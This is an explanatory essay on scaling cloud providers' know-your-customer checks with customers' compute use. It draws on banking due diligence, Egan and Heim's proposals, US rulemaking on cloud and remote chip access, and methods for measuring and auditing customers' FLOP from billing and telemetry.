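# Scaling Cloud Customer Checks with the Amount of Compute Used

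## Customer checks in banking and in the cloud

Cloud computing means renting computers over a network. A company can pay a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to use machines in the provider's data centres instead of buying and housing its own. Many developers of artificial intelligence (AI) rent because training a large AI model takes thousands of accelerators (specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100), and buying that many is slow and expensive.

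Cloud providers therefore do business directly with people who are building powerful AI systems, and governments and researchers have begun to ask how much a provider ought to know about them. Banks have dealt with a similar question for decades through customer due diligence, often called know-your-customer or KYC, which means finding out and verifying who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Several proposals would apply this practice to cloud providers. One version scales the checks with compute, the amount of computing work a customer does. The provider checks every customer lightly at signup and investigates closely only those whose use passes a set amount.

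### What a cloud provider sells

*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists five essential characteristics of cloud computing. Two of them matter a great deal for customer checks. The first is self-service, which lets customers obtain server time automatically, without dealing with the provider's staff. A provider can therefore have a very large number of customers its staff have never spoken to. The second is metering. Cloud systems measure what customers use, usually for billing, so the provider already has a record of how much each one uses.

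The products themselves vary in how much the customer commits to and how much the provider can see.

An *on-demand instance* is a virtual machine, a part of a physical server that software makes available as a separate computer. The customer starts it from a web page or a script, pays by the hour or second, and switches it off when the work is done.

A *reserved cluster* is a group of servers, joined by a fast network, that one customer books for months or years. Large training runs need clusters because the accelerators have to exchange results constantly. Customers tend to book reserved clusters through sales staff and sign a contract.

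A *bare-metal server* is a whole physical machine without the provider's virtualisation software between the customer and the hardware. The customer controls nearly everything that runs on it, so the provider can see less of what runs there.

All of these count as infrastructure as a service in Mell and Grance's terms, because the customer can run whatever software it likes. With a *managed service*, the provider runs more of the software. It may take a customer's data and training code and choose the machines, or host a finished model and answer requests. The customer of a hosted model doesn't rent accelerators directly, and may pay by the request or the amount of text instead of by the hour. Anyone who writes a rule about volume has to decide whether such use counts.

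Resellers buy cloud capacity in bulk and rent it out again, sometimes with their own software or support. The owner of the data centre then has a contract with the reseller, and the final user's name may appear only in the reseller's files.

### What a provider knows about its customers

At an ordinary signup, a provider collects a name, an email address, often a phone number, and a payment card with a billing address. The card is the most useful of these because it gives the provider some assurance of getting paid and means that a bank has probably checked the cardholder. The provider can't learn from it who owns a company or what the company plans to do. Providers also commonly cap the number of accelerators that a new account can start, and a customer who wants more has to request a higher limit. These caps are a crude form of tiering by volume, though providers adopted them to limit fraud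 and manage scarce stock.

The law has not required much more. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US cloud providers had no obligation to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced AI hardware. Export controls did not require this either. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs them, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), describes this guidance as widely cited and treats the new US rule on renting advanced chips (the "remote access rule"), in force since 19 November 2026, as a significant exception to it. The remote access rule covers only certain customers.

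A provider learns much more from a large order than from a signup form. Egan and Heim note that a customer who orders a cluster generally has to specify the kind of machines and how the provider should network them, and that the contract often fixes the total amount of compute at the start. The provider knows all this without looking at the customer's code or data.

Purpose is much harder to establish. A provider can ask what the compute is for, but it has few ways to test the answer, partly because training a new model and running a finished one for millions of users can both take enormous amounts of computing. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data. Any system of cloud checks therefore starts with good information on how much compute customers use, thin but easily improved information on who they are,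 and little beyond their word on what the compute is for.

### How banks check customers

Customer due diligence in banking grew out of laws against money laundering and, later, the financing of terrorism. The main US law is the Bank Secrecy Act. Due diligence has several parts, and people outside the field often mistake the simplest one for the whole.

*Identification* means collecting a person's name, date of birth and address, or a company's registered name, legal form and office. *Verification* means checking those details against a source the customer did not write, such as a passport or a government company register. Asking for a name on a web form is identification but not verification.

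When the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its *beneficial owner*, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. One US definition, which Egan and Heim cite, covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it, directly or indirectly. For example, a woman who owns all of a holding company that owns a third of the customer is a beneficial owner, even though she is not one of the customer's shareholders.

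The bank then asks about the *purpose* of the account and *monitors* later activity by comparing it with the answer. If a bakery opens an account for its daily takings and soon starts receiving large transfers from abroad, the bank has reason to ask questions and may have to report the activity to the government. In the United States, banks send these reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the Treasury.

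Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Customer checks take up a firm's time and sometimes lose it business, so a duty to perform them is weak evidence that firms do so.

Banks do not apply every step with equal force to every customer. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that the G7 countries founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations that member countries write into their own laws. At their centre is the *risk-based approach*. A bank assesses how likely a customer is to be laundering money, looking at the kind of customer, the countries involved, the product and the way the customer reaches the bank, and it fits the depth of its checks to that assessment.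 The FATF's recommendations provide for three levels:

- **Simplified due diligence** is for customers with a demonstrably lower risk. The bank still has to know who they are, but it may, for example, verify identity shortly after opening the account, refresh its records less often, or infer the purpose from the type of account. It may not take these shortcuts where it suspects money laundering.
- **Standard due diligence** is the default, and consists of all the steps above.
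- **Enhanced due diligence** is for higher risk. The bank gathers more information about the customer and the reasons for its transactions, asks where the money came from, requires a senior manager to approve the relationship, and watches the account more closely.

Some triggers for the enhanced level do not depend on the bank's judgement. The FATF publishes a list of high-risk jurisdictions and calls on its members to apply enhanced due diligence to customers from them. In August 2023 the list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

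### Size as one trigger among several

Money laundering law also uses amounts of money, but compute tiers are only partly comparable, as the European Union's current law shows. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) is in force, and its duties begin to bind most firms in July 2027. Article 19, *Application of customer due diligence measures* (2024), requires checks whenever a firm establishes a business relationship, meaning one that both sides expect to last or to repeat, with no minimum amount. Someone who opens a current account and never keeps more than EUR 50 in it still goes through due diligence.

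For "occasional" transactions, where the customer has no lasting relationship with the firm, the need for checks depends on the amount. The threshold is generally EUR 10,000, but a summary by the European Parliament gives lower figures for two riskier cases: EUR 3,000 for cash and EUR 1,000 for crypto-asset firms. Firms must also check customers when they suspect money laundering or doubt that earlier identity data were true.

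Size alone is not enough at the top of the scale either. Another article of the European Union regulation covers customers for whom a firm handles at least EUR 5 million through personalised services. It applies only if the firm has already identified the relationship as higher-risk and the customer's total assets are also large.

Banks use transaction size mainly to decide when to check customers without accounts, and they check account holders whatever they deposit. Cloud customers are account holders, so if cloud providers copied banks, a student who opened an account to rent one accelerator for an afternoon would have to go through identification, verification and questions about purpose, with at most some simplification. Scaling checks with compute use is more lenient toward small customers, and it gives size a much bigger role than banking law does.

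### An illustrative three-tier scheme

A minimal tiering scheme for the cloud needs two boundaries, each an amount of compute at which a customer moves to stricter checks. The scheme below is illustrative, and no law prescribes it. It gives no numbers for the boundaries because its structure doesn't depend on them.

| Tier | Who is in it | What the provider does |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Every customer, from signup | Collects name, contact details, country and means of payment, and compares the name with sanctions lists |
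| Tier 2 | Customers above the first boundary | Verifies identity or company registration, finds the beneficial owners, and asks what the compute is for |
| Tier 3 | Customers above the second boundary | Carries out enhanced due diligence, the closer investigation reserved for higher risk, and keeps the customer under review |

A start-up that wants to train models for reading medical scans might sign up with a company card and rent a few on-demand instances for experiments, which keeps it in Tier 1. If it then rents more machines for longer and its total passes the first boundary, the provider asks for registration documents and the owners' names, and checks both. If it later wants to reserve a cluster large enough to take it over the second boundary, the provider's compliance staff look closely at the company and its plans. They never contact a hobbyist who still rents one machine at weekends.

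Even with this simple scheme, a provider has to choose a unit for measuring use, a period over which to add it up (the aggregation window), and a rule for when several accounts belong to one customer. Resellers complicate the scheme. A provider that treats the reseller as its customer sees a single account that soon passes the second boundary, though each of the reseller's clients may be as small as the hobbyist. Checking the reseller's ownership closely gives the provider no information about those clients. The reseller has to either apply the same tiers to them or pass their details to the provider. Egan and Heim take the second approach when they include investigating "sublessors", where relevant, among the checks a provider might make.

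Tiers 1, 2 and 3 resemble the FATF's simplified, standard and enhanced levels, but the method of assigning customers differs. A bank assigns a level after weighing several kinds of risk, while the cloud scheme assigns a tier based only on metered compute use. This makes the result predictable for the customer and cheap for the provider. It also means that a customer with alarming ownership and modest use stays in Tier 1 unless the provider adds another trigger, such as suspicion, which the European regulation uses.

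### How tiering by volume differs from other rules

The simplest alternative is to check every customer in the same way, but one check then has to suit both a hobbyist and a company renting ten thousand accelerators. A strict check gives up much of the self-service that Mell and Grance list first among the features of cloud computing. With a light check, the provider learns no more about the large customer than it can from the card details.

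Governments can also sort customers by nationality, which for a company usually means where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. US export policy tends to do this. BIS (2026) presented the remote access rule as a way to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company therefore counts. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, and that BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule applies only above a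 set amount of chip capacity, so it also takes volume into account. The customer checks in a January 2026 Federal Register rule on chip exports to China rely on identity alone. The recipient of the chips must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to keep prohibited parties from using them remotely.

To sort customers by nationality, a cloud provider must identify each customer's ultimate parent before clearing any of them, and a customer with something to hide will falsify that information. Sorting by volume requires only the billing records that the provider already compiles. A rule based only on nationality would flag a tiny Chinese firm renting one accelerator but not a large American laboratory, while a rule based only on volume would flag the laboratory but not the firm. Which rule is better depends on whether the concern is a particular country's access to chips or powerful AI models in general.

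Rules can also bind the model's developer directly, for instance by requiring it to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release. Such rules cover developers that own their data centres, which provider checks miss unless the law treats these developers as providers to themselves. Egan and Heim consider that extension desirable. Provider checks have an advantage with developers who want to stay unknown to regulators, because they still have to open an account with someone if they rent compute. BlueDot Impact, which explains AI safety topics for newcomers, describes another kind of customer check, in which AI companies vet the users of their finished models. For example, a security firm might ask a model to find weaknesses in a bank's software. This may take very little compute, so the amount used would be a poor guide to whether the AI company should look more closely.

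## The argument for scaling checks with compute

A provider cannot tell from a customer's compute bill who owns the company or what it intends, so anyone who wants the bill to decide which customers get a close check has to explain why. The explanation that researchers give comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. The most capable AI models need very large amounts of compute.
2. Few cloud customers use that much.
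3. Providers can see how much each customer uses.
4. Close checks are costly.
5. So providers should reserve close checks for their largest users.

Egan and Heim make all of these points in their October 2023 paper, though not as a list. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the harms most worth preventing come from the most capable models. Without that assumption, the premises show only that large customers are convenient to check.

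### What the researchers' proposals do with volume

Egan and Heim want a provider's duties to begin at a set amount of total compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a chip performs. They suggested the amount used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 2. Only a handful of models had used that much when they wrote. Above the threshold, a provider would verify the customer and its owners, keep records, and report any customer that matched a government description of high risk.

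Egan and Heim say less about customers below the threshold, but one of their recommendations would create a tiered system. In January 2021 President Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers, as a measure against hackers. Egan and Heim suggested merging that scheme with theirs, so that providers would apply light checks to all customers and full due diligence to those above the threshold.

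Two months later, Heim and Egan (2023) sent BIS, the export control agency, a comment titled *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*. By then, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 had required the Commerce Department to make cloud providers report foreign customers who trained certain large models, and had set the initial threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Heim and Egan supported this threshold because it excluded existing models and would capture the next generation.

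The comment also covers customers below the threshold. Every six months, providers would tell the Commerce Department how much AI compute they had contracted to each region of the world. A sharp rise in small-scale use from China might mean that developers there were splitting up their work to avoid reports, or renting abroad for small jobs to keep their own chips free for training. Providers would also share information on customers approaching the threshold. Someone renting a single accelerator would appear only in a regional total. A company renting ordinary servers for its website would not appear at all, because the comment concerns only the advanced AI chips that US export rules control.

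In both texts, whom a provider must turn away also depends partly on how much compute the customer uses. Egan and Heim would require providers to get a licence before supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List, a US government list of organisations that face export restrictions. They oppose a general ban on Chinese customers. They argue that a Chinese firm renting a few chips gains nothing it couldn't get at home, and that a provider can cut off a cloud customer at any moment, whereas an exporter can't recall a shipped chip.

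### Does capability still need so much compute?

The evidence that capable models need large amounts of compute is mostly historical. Egan and Heim reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, and that models trained with more of it had typically been more capable. Nobody uses the largest amounts of compute by accident. Heim and Egan calculated that a run of 10²⁶ operations in 60 days would take at least 48,000 Nvidia H100s, if the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed. That is about 69 million accelerator-hours (one accelerator rented for one hour), which would cost roughly $350 million at $5 an hour.

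However, the compute needed for a given level of capability keeps falling as developers find better methods. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. That figure leaves out earlier experiments. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was comparable with leading American models of that year. The run took about a twenty-fifth of the 69 million hours needed to reach 10²⁶ operations, so a threshold set at that level would have missed it.

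Defenders of the premise can reply that better methods help everyone. A developer with twenty-five times as much compute can adopt them too, so the most capable model will probably still be one of those trained with the most compute. This is a good answer if the aim is to know who leads the field, but it offers little reassurance to a government worried about one particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen, because better methods reduce the compute needed to build that capability whoever is in the lead.

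Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly, lowering it as training becomes more efficient or raising it if society gets better at coping with powerful models. They also expected developers' training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, a developer using a sixteenth of the threshold in late 2023 would reach it after four doublings, between late 2025 and late 2027. Even a fixed threshold therefore covers more customers each year, and a falling one covers more still.

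### Large users who train nothing

That growth makes it harder to claim that few customers use this much compute. The claim was reasonable in 2023, when Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organisations were training at the 10²⁶ scale. In their October paper, they expected most customers to use far less than the threshold, a few to use far more, and hardly any to fall in between.

But customers also rent accelerators for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A company that keeps about 7,900 H100s running for a year also uses 69 million accelerator-hours, and it might do so by serving a chatbot built on somebody else's model. The October paper covers training and leaves out inference, but a provider that counts accelerator-hours can't exclude inference so easily, because it charges for both in the same way.

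Checking a large customer that turns out not to be building a frontier model does little harm. A company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on compute already has registration papers and lawyers, and answering questions for a few weeks costs it little compared with its compute bill. The provider can also narrow down which customers may be training models without looking at their data. Heim and Egan point out that a training cluster has heavy traffic between its accelerators and little with the outside world, while an inference cluster sends a steady flow of answers to many different internet addresses. The case for scaling checks with compute therefore depends less on every large user building a frontier model than on large users remaining few enough for someone to look at each of them properly.

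### What one provider can see

A provider's billing records cover only its own sales, so a customer could stay below the threshold at each of three companies and be far above it in total. Egan and Heim want providers to share information about such customers, but acknowledge that US antitrust law may limit what competitors can tell each other. This gap matters less for the largest training runs, because developers want all the accelerators in one cluster. Inference needs fast links only within small groups of accelerators, so a customer can divide it among providers much more easily.

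### The cost of looking closely

The main evidence that close checks are expensive comes from banking. Heim and Egan cite an estimate that compliance with financial crime rules cost firms in the United States and Canada $56.7 billion in 2022. They expect cloud checks to cost far less, because banks have to check every customer, while cloud providers would fully check only those above 10²⁶ operations.

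Collecting documents is a small part of checking a customer. Egan and Heim expect companies to have their ownership details ready, because their banks will already have asked for them, so a provider could ask every customer for the same documents. But someone would still have to read them, follow up on whatever is missing and decide what to make of an odd answer, and that work grows with the number of customers. A signup that now takes minutes would wait for a reviewer. Customers who have done nothing suspicious would also hand over personal information that the provider then has to protect.

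Another objection, which Heim and Egan raise themselves, is that required checks may add little for the largest customers, because providers already look closely at anyone who places an order worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They answer that some companies do only what the law strictly requires, and that a common duty would give the government consistent reports. This is a fair answer, but it suggests that the gain from checking the largest customers would come more from what the government learns than from what the provider does.

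### The Commerce Department's proposal of January 2024

The US government's first attempt at cloud customer checks depended much less on how much customers used. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out Trump's 2021 order and Biden's 2023 order. The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would have required US providers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little they used. It covered free trials and services unrelated to AI, such as content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors.

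Each provider would have run a *customer identification programme*, a written set of procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' details. The provider would have collected the same minimum from every customer, American or foreign: name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. The Bureau left out national identification numbers because it thought verifying them would be unduly burdensome. The provider would then have worked out which customers were foreign and verified their identities, along with those of any foreign beneficial owners. It would not have had to verify American customers unless a foreign owner joined the account or the customer resold part of it to a foreigner.

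The Bureau let providers verify customers with documents or other evidence, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who each customer was. Procedures could vary with risk, and the proposal listed the risks to consider: the types of service offered, the ways of opening an account, the identifying information available and the customer base. The list did not include how much compute a customer used. Providers also needed a plan for customers they could not verify, such as refusing the account, watching it more closely or closing it. They would have had to keep records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Each year, they would also have had to certify their programme to the Department and disclose how many foreign accounts remained unverified.

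The Bureau treated American resellers as providers, subject to the same duties. Foreign resellers would have needed their own identification programmes, and a provider with evidence that a reseller had no working programme would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

The Secretary of Commerce could have exempted a provider, a foreign reseller, or a particular type of account or customer from the identification programme. To qualify, a provider would have needed a second programme to deter abuse. The board or a senior manager would have overseen staff as they listed warning signs, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, watched for them, responded to them and kept the list up to date. The Secretary would also have considered whether the provider cooperated with police investigations and took part in an industry group for sharing data on abuse. An exemption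 for a type of account might in principle have covered small accounts, but the Secretary would have based the decision on security practice, not account size. The Secretary could have withdrawn an exemption at any time.

The amount of compute entered the proposal through a separate duty to report training runs, which had no exemptions. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of accelerator and the developer's security practices. The Bureau left the technical conditions for a reportable model to later interpretive rules and said they might include a quantity of compute.

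Even if the Bureau had set a number, its threshold would have worked differently from Egan and Heim's. Theirs counts a customer's total compute use, which the provider can calculate from its bills. The Bureau wanted to count the operations in a training run, so the provider would have needed some idea of what the customer was doing. The duty would have applied only to providers with "knowledge" of such a run, but the Bureau defined knowledge to include awareness of a high probability, and it inferred that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts. A run might have become reportable partway through, if new results gave the provider reason to think the model would be more capable than planned.

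The proposal drew heavy criticism. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, shared the government's goal, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that several deficiencies would make the proposed solutions ineffective. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, saw "fatal flaws" in the proposal and expected it to harm a wide range of companies, internet users who value their privacy, and ultimately US national security. Neither criticism is an argument for volume tiers, but a tiered scheme would spare most of the companies and users the i2Coalition was worried about.

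The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the Department had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. That order was the basis for the training-run reports and the duties concerning foreign resellers. He kept his own 2021 order, the basis for verifying foreign customers, but the January 2024 proposal was not binding. When BIS addressed rented compute again in November 2026, with the remote access rule, it used export control law instead.

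### Harms that need little compute

In 2024, the Bureau had a good reason to leave out a volume threshold for identity checks. It was targeting foreign hackers who rent ordinary servers, use them to steal data or spy, and move to other servers before investigators catch up. They need hardly any compute, so a scheme that looked closely only at large users would have missed nearly all of them.

Some dangerous uses of AI also need little compute. Egan and Heim concede that models built without massive amounts of compute already raised concerns about biochemical weapons in 2023, and they cite research on the misuse of drug-discovery AI. Other small models could help with targeted cyberattacks. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) also accept in a footnote that some of the most concerning uses may not need much compute.

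Egan and Heim reply that a threshold low enough to catch every such model would produce too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They would leave these risks to other safeguards, such as cooperation between government and industry on cyberattacks and intelligence work on known groups. This is a sound defence of their own scheme, because they designed it for powerful models trained with a great deal of compute. It gives less support to a general system of customer checks that relies on the amount of compute alone.

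The spread of finished models makes the problem worse. A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, as DeepSeek did with V3. Anyone can then download the model and run it. Users can also *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples to change what it does well or what it refuses to do. In either case, the customer benefits from a large training run that somebody else paid for, perhaps years earlier and with a different provider. That run may have passed every check, and the customer's own bill could be a few hundred dollars.

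Scale still matters for some of this use. A volume threshold won't find someone who wants instructions for making a toxin, because that takes a single machine for an afternoon. But someone who wants thousands of copies of a model to search for weaknesses in computer networks around the clock needs many accelerators, and these will show up in the provider's accounts. A threshold that counts all accelerator use, not just training runs, would catch the second customer. To do so early, however, it would have to be far below 10²⁶ operations, where it would also catch a great many ordinary businesses.

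### If only some of the premises hold

If capable models became much cheaper to train, a volume threshold would still identify the biggest spenders, probably including the leading developers. But providers could no longer assume that a customer below the threshold lacked a dangerous model. The government could lower the threshold as training costs fell, but this would require more checks.

If large users stop being rare, providers would still do well to examine the largest customers first, but their budgets would no longer cover checks on every large user. They would need either more staff or a further test to narrow the group, such as whether the customer is training a model.

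Measurement problems have a narrower effect. Customers who split their work among providers would escape a threshold that each provider applies alone. The threshold would still apply to customers who do not try to hide and those whose training runs are too tightly connected to split. The second group includes the developers Egan and Heim had in mind, so their scheme could work fairly well with incomplete information, but a scheme meant to cover inference could not.

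If close checks became cheap, perhaps because software did most of the checking, providers would have little reason to reserve them for large customers. They could check every customer properly from the start, as banks do. The remaining argument for lighter checks on small customers would be their privacy and convenience, which might not persuade someone who worried mainly about small-scale misuse.

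Finally, even if all four premises are true, the most worrying harms could still come from small users. The premises would then support only an order in which to investigate customers. A provider with enough staff to investigate a hundred customers a year would do better to start with the hundred largest than with a hundred chosen at random, but it should still investigate a customer with one accelerator if the police asked about them.

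## Measuring how much compute a customer uses

A provider that wants to investigate its largest customers first has to decide what "largest" means. Suppose one customer rents 758 H100s for a day and another rents a single H100 for 758 days. Both pay for 18,192 hours of accelerator time. The first customer could have run hundreds of copies of an AI model at once, while the second never had more than one chip. Neither bill shows how much computation the chips did, and they may have sat idle the whole time.

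### Capacity, accelerator-hours and operations

Proposals for customer checks use three quantities and often run them together.

*Capacity* is the computing power a customer holds at a given moment. A provider can express it as a number of chips or, if the chips differ, as aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance (TPP). US export controls use TPP to measure a chip's speed.

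*Accelerator-hours* measure the chip time a customer has rented over a period, whether or not the chips did anything.

*FLOP* measure the arithmetic the chips performed. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second, which is a speed and so belongs with capacity.

Similarly, a van-hire company knows how many vans a customer has hired and for how many days, but it has to read the odometers to find out how far they were driven.

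| Quantity | What it mainly indicates | How well the provider knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | How fast the customer could train a model, or how many copies of one it could run at once | Exactly, for chips it supplies |
| Accelerator-hours | What the customer spends, and the most work it could have done | Exactly, from billing |
| FLOP | The size of the largest model the customer could have trained | Only by estimate |

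Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, pair capacity with caps on what a provider may supply and FLOP with training-run thresholds. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) give reasons that fit this division in *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of how cloud providers could help enforce AI rules. They expect new capabilities to appear first in models trained with large amounts of compute. Once a model is trained, the compute it uses depends on how many copies are running and how fast. FLOP is therefore the better measure if the concern is a developer training a dangerous new model, and capacity is better if the concern is thousands of copies attacking computer networks.

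Heim and colleagues want providers to estimate both speed and total work, because a customer can train a model in stages at different providers. For example, a customer might rent 32,500 H100s for 30 days from each of three providers in turn. If the chips averaged 40 percent of their top speed, they would perform a total of about 10²⁶ operations, but each provider would count only a third of that. Each provider could still tell from the chips' combined speed that they could reach 10²⁶ operations within three months.

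### Converting chips into operations

AI chips spend most of their time multiplying pairs of numbers and adding the results to a running total. According to a National Law Review (2026) guide to the remote access rule, TPP is twice the peak rate of these multiply-and-add steps, times the *bit length*, the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. The doubling is there because each step contains two operations. Dividing by the bit length therefore gives a chip's peak speed:

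Peak operations per second (in trillions) = TPP ÷ bit length

The work done over a period follows from the speed:

FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds × utilisation

*Utilisation* is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve on average. Avellar and Grunewald use the same formula.

For example, suppose a customer has access to 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. Access above this amount counts as significant under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the US remote access rule. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the customer has the equivalent of about 758 H100s. At 16-bit precision, a common choice for AI training, their combined peak speed is 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷. At that speed, they need about 13.3 million seconds, or 154 days, to perform 10²⁵ operations.

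Real clusters don't run at peak speed for months. With the 40 percent utilisation that Heim and Egan assumed in their 2023 comment, everything takes two and a half times as long:

| 12,000,000 aggregate TPP at 16-bit precision | At peak speed | At 40 percent utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | 154 days | 386 days |
| FLOP in one year | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁴ |
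| Time to perform 10²⁶ FLOP | 4.2 years | 10.6 years |

A customer of this size would use far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but it could still train a strong model. In 154 days, 758 H100s provide 2.8 million accelerator-hours, about as many as DeepSeek reported using for the final training run of V3 on the closely related H800.

The same calculation in reverse converts a FLOP threshold into accelerator-hours. One H100 at peak performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour at 16 bits, so 10²⁶ operations take about 28 million H100-hours. At 40 percent utilisation they take 70 million, which agrees with Heim and Egan's estimate apart from rounding. Heim and colleagues put the same threshold at around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilisation, which is 130 million hours. At that utilisation the calculation gives only about 83 million hours, or 38,000 chips over 90 days, so their estimate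 is more than 50 percent higher. A regulator converting a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold into H100-hours could therefore find a calculation to support 28, 70 or 130 million.

The lowest of these numbers is useful even though no customer reaches peak speed. Heim and colleagues call the work that rented chips could do in the available time a *theoretical compute budget*. Calculated at peak speed, it is the most computation a customer could have done. A customer who rented 5 million H100-hours last year cannot have performed 10²⁶ operations on them. The provider can rule that customer out from the bill alone and do the harder work of estimating utilisation only for the few who rented enough hours to have reached 10²⁶.

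### What a provider's records contain

Heim and colleagues looked at what data providers hold, drawing on conversations with providers and on the privacy policies of large and small ones. Besides customer details such as names and card numbers, which help with identity but which customers can fake, they describe four kinds of records:

| Records | Examples | Do providers collect them? | Can customers distort them? |
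|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Hardware requested, hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes, to keep the service running | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Server telemetry | How busy the accelerators' cores and memory are | Some do | Yes, probably at a cost in performance |
| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

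*Billing lines* list the hours for each type of machine. The hours are a better guide to compute use than the dollar total, which also depends on discounts and free credits. Major providers do not publish exactly how they allocate machines and invoice customers, but Heim and colleagues reason that all of them must have internal systems that record this accurately.

*Allocation logs* show which machines went to which customer and when. Combined with a map of the provider's network, they also show whether the machines could have worked together. The bill for 1,000 accelerators may be the same whether they are in one tightly connected cluster or scattered over ten cities, but a customer would struggle to use the scattered ones for a single training run.

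*Chip telemetry* comes closest to measuring FLOP. Accelerators contain performance counters, small circuits that count events such as executed instructions, though the provider may need the chip maker's software to read them. The provider can multiply each core's activity by its peak capacity and the time in use, and add up the results. Heim and colleagues call the total an *empirical compute budget*. This method can overstate the work, since a core may be counted as active while it waits for data from memory. The provider can compare this estimate with a second one based on the rate at which data moves in and out of memory.

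*Network telemetry* shows which servers are exchanging data and so are probably working on the same job. Providers also meter traffic in and out of the data centre, and sometimes charge for it. Heavy traffic with another site might mean that machines there are part of the same training run, in which case counting compute at only one site misses some of it. Traffic patterns can also help a provider tell training from other work, which is a separate problem from measuring the amount.

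Providers that cannot read the chips' counters can use power consumption instead. A working accelerator draws far more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to work, so the provider must calibrate the relationship for each type of chip. In interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect data on their servers and clusters to improve their services.

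None of this requires a provider to read a customer's code or data. But Heim and colleagues warn that some telemetry could reveal details of a customer's work, and they want providers to state clearly in their terms of service what they collect and how they use it.

### Compute provisioning audits

Avellar and Grunewald turn these records into a procedure, the *compute provisioning audit*. They designed it for a possible US rule that would limit how much compute foreign cloud providers may sell to certain customers. A provider that tiers its customers by FLOP would have to do much the same calculation. It has four steps:

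1. The provider collects the allocation logs and the billing or usage records for the period, linked to each customer's identifier, along with any data on utilisation or power.
2. It calculates the FLOP for each customer with the formula above. If it can't measure utilisation, it applies a default rate to the billed accelerator-hours or estimates the work from power consumption.
3. It adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours on the bill.
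4. Twice a year, it reports each customer's total to BIS or to an accredited auditor, supported by the billing and utilisation records.

Suppose a customer reserves 1,000 H100s for 90 days, or 2.16 million accelerator-hours. The logs show a 60-day training run at 40 percent utilisation, followed by 30 days of experiments at 10 percent. The training run used 2.05 × 10²⁴ operations and the experiments used 0.26 × 10²⁴, for a total of 2.3 × 10²⁴. The two jobs account for all 2.16 million billed hours, so the logs match the bill. A provider without utilisation data would report 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations if it applied a 40 percent default to the whole reservation, or 7.7 × 10²⁴ if it assumed peak speed throughout.

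The comparison with billed hours would expose a job missing from the logs but not a wrong utilisation rate, which leaves the hours unchanged. The provider also carries out every step itself, and the auditor receives the finished report with its supporting records. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposals involve some trust in the companies supplying the documents, since those companies could falsify them. They rate the audit's effectiveness as medium. The system for accrediting auditors does not exist yet, and the online platform for sending the reports to BIS is also only a proposal.

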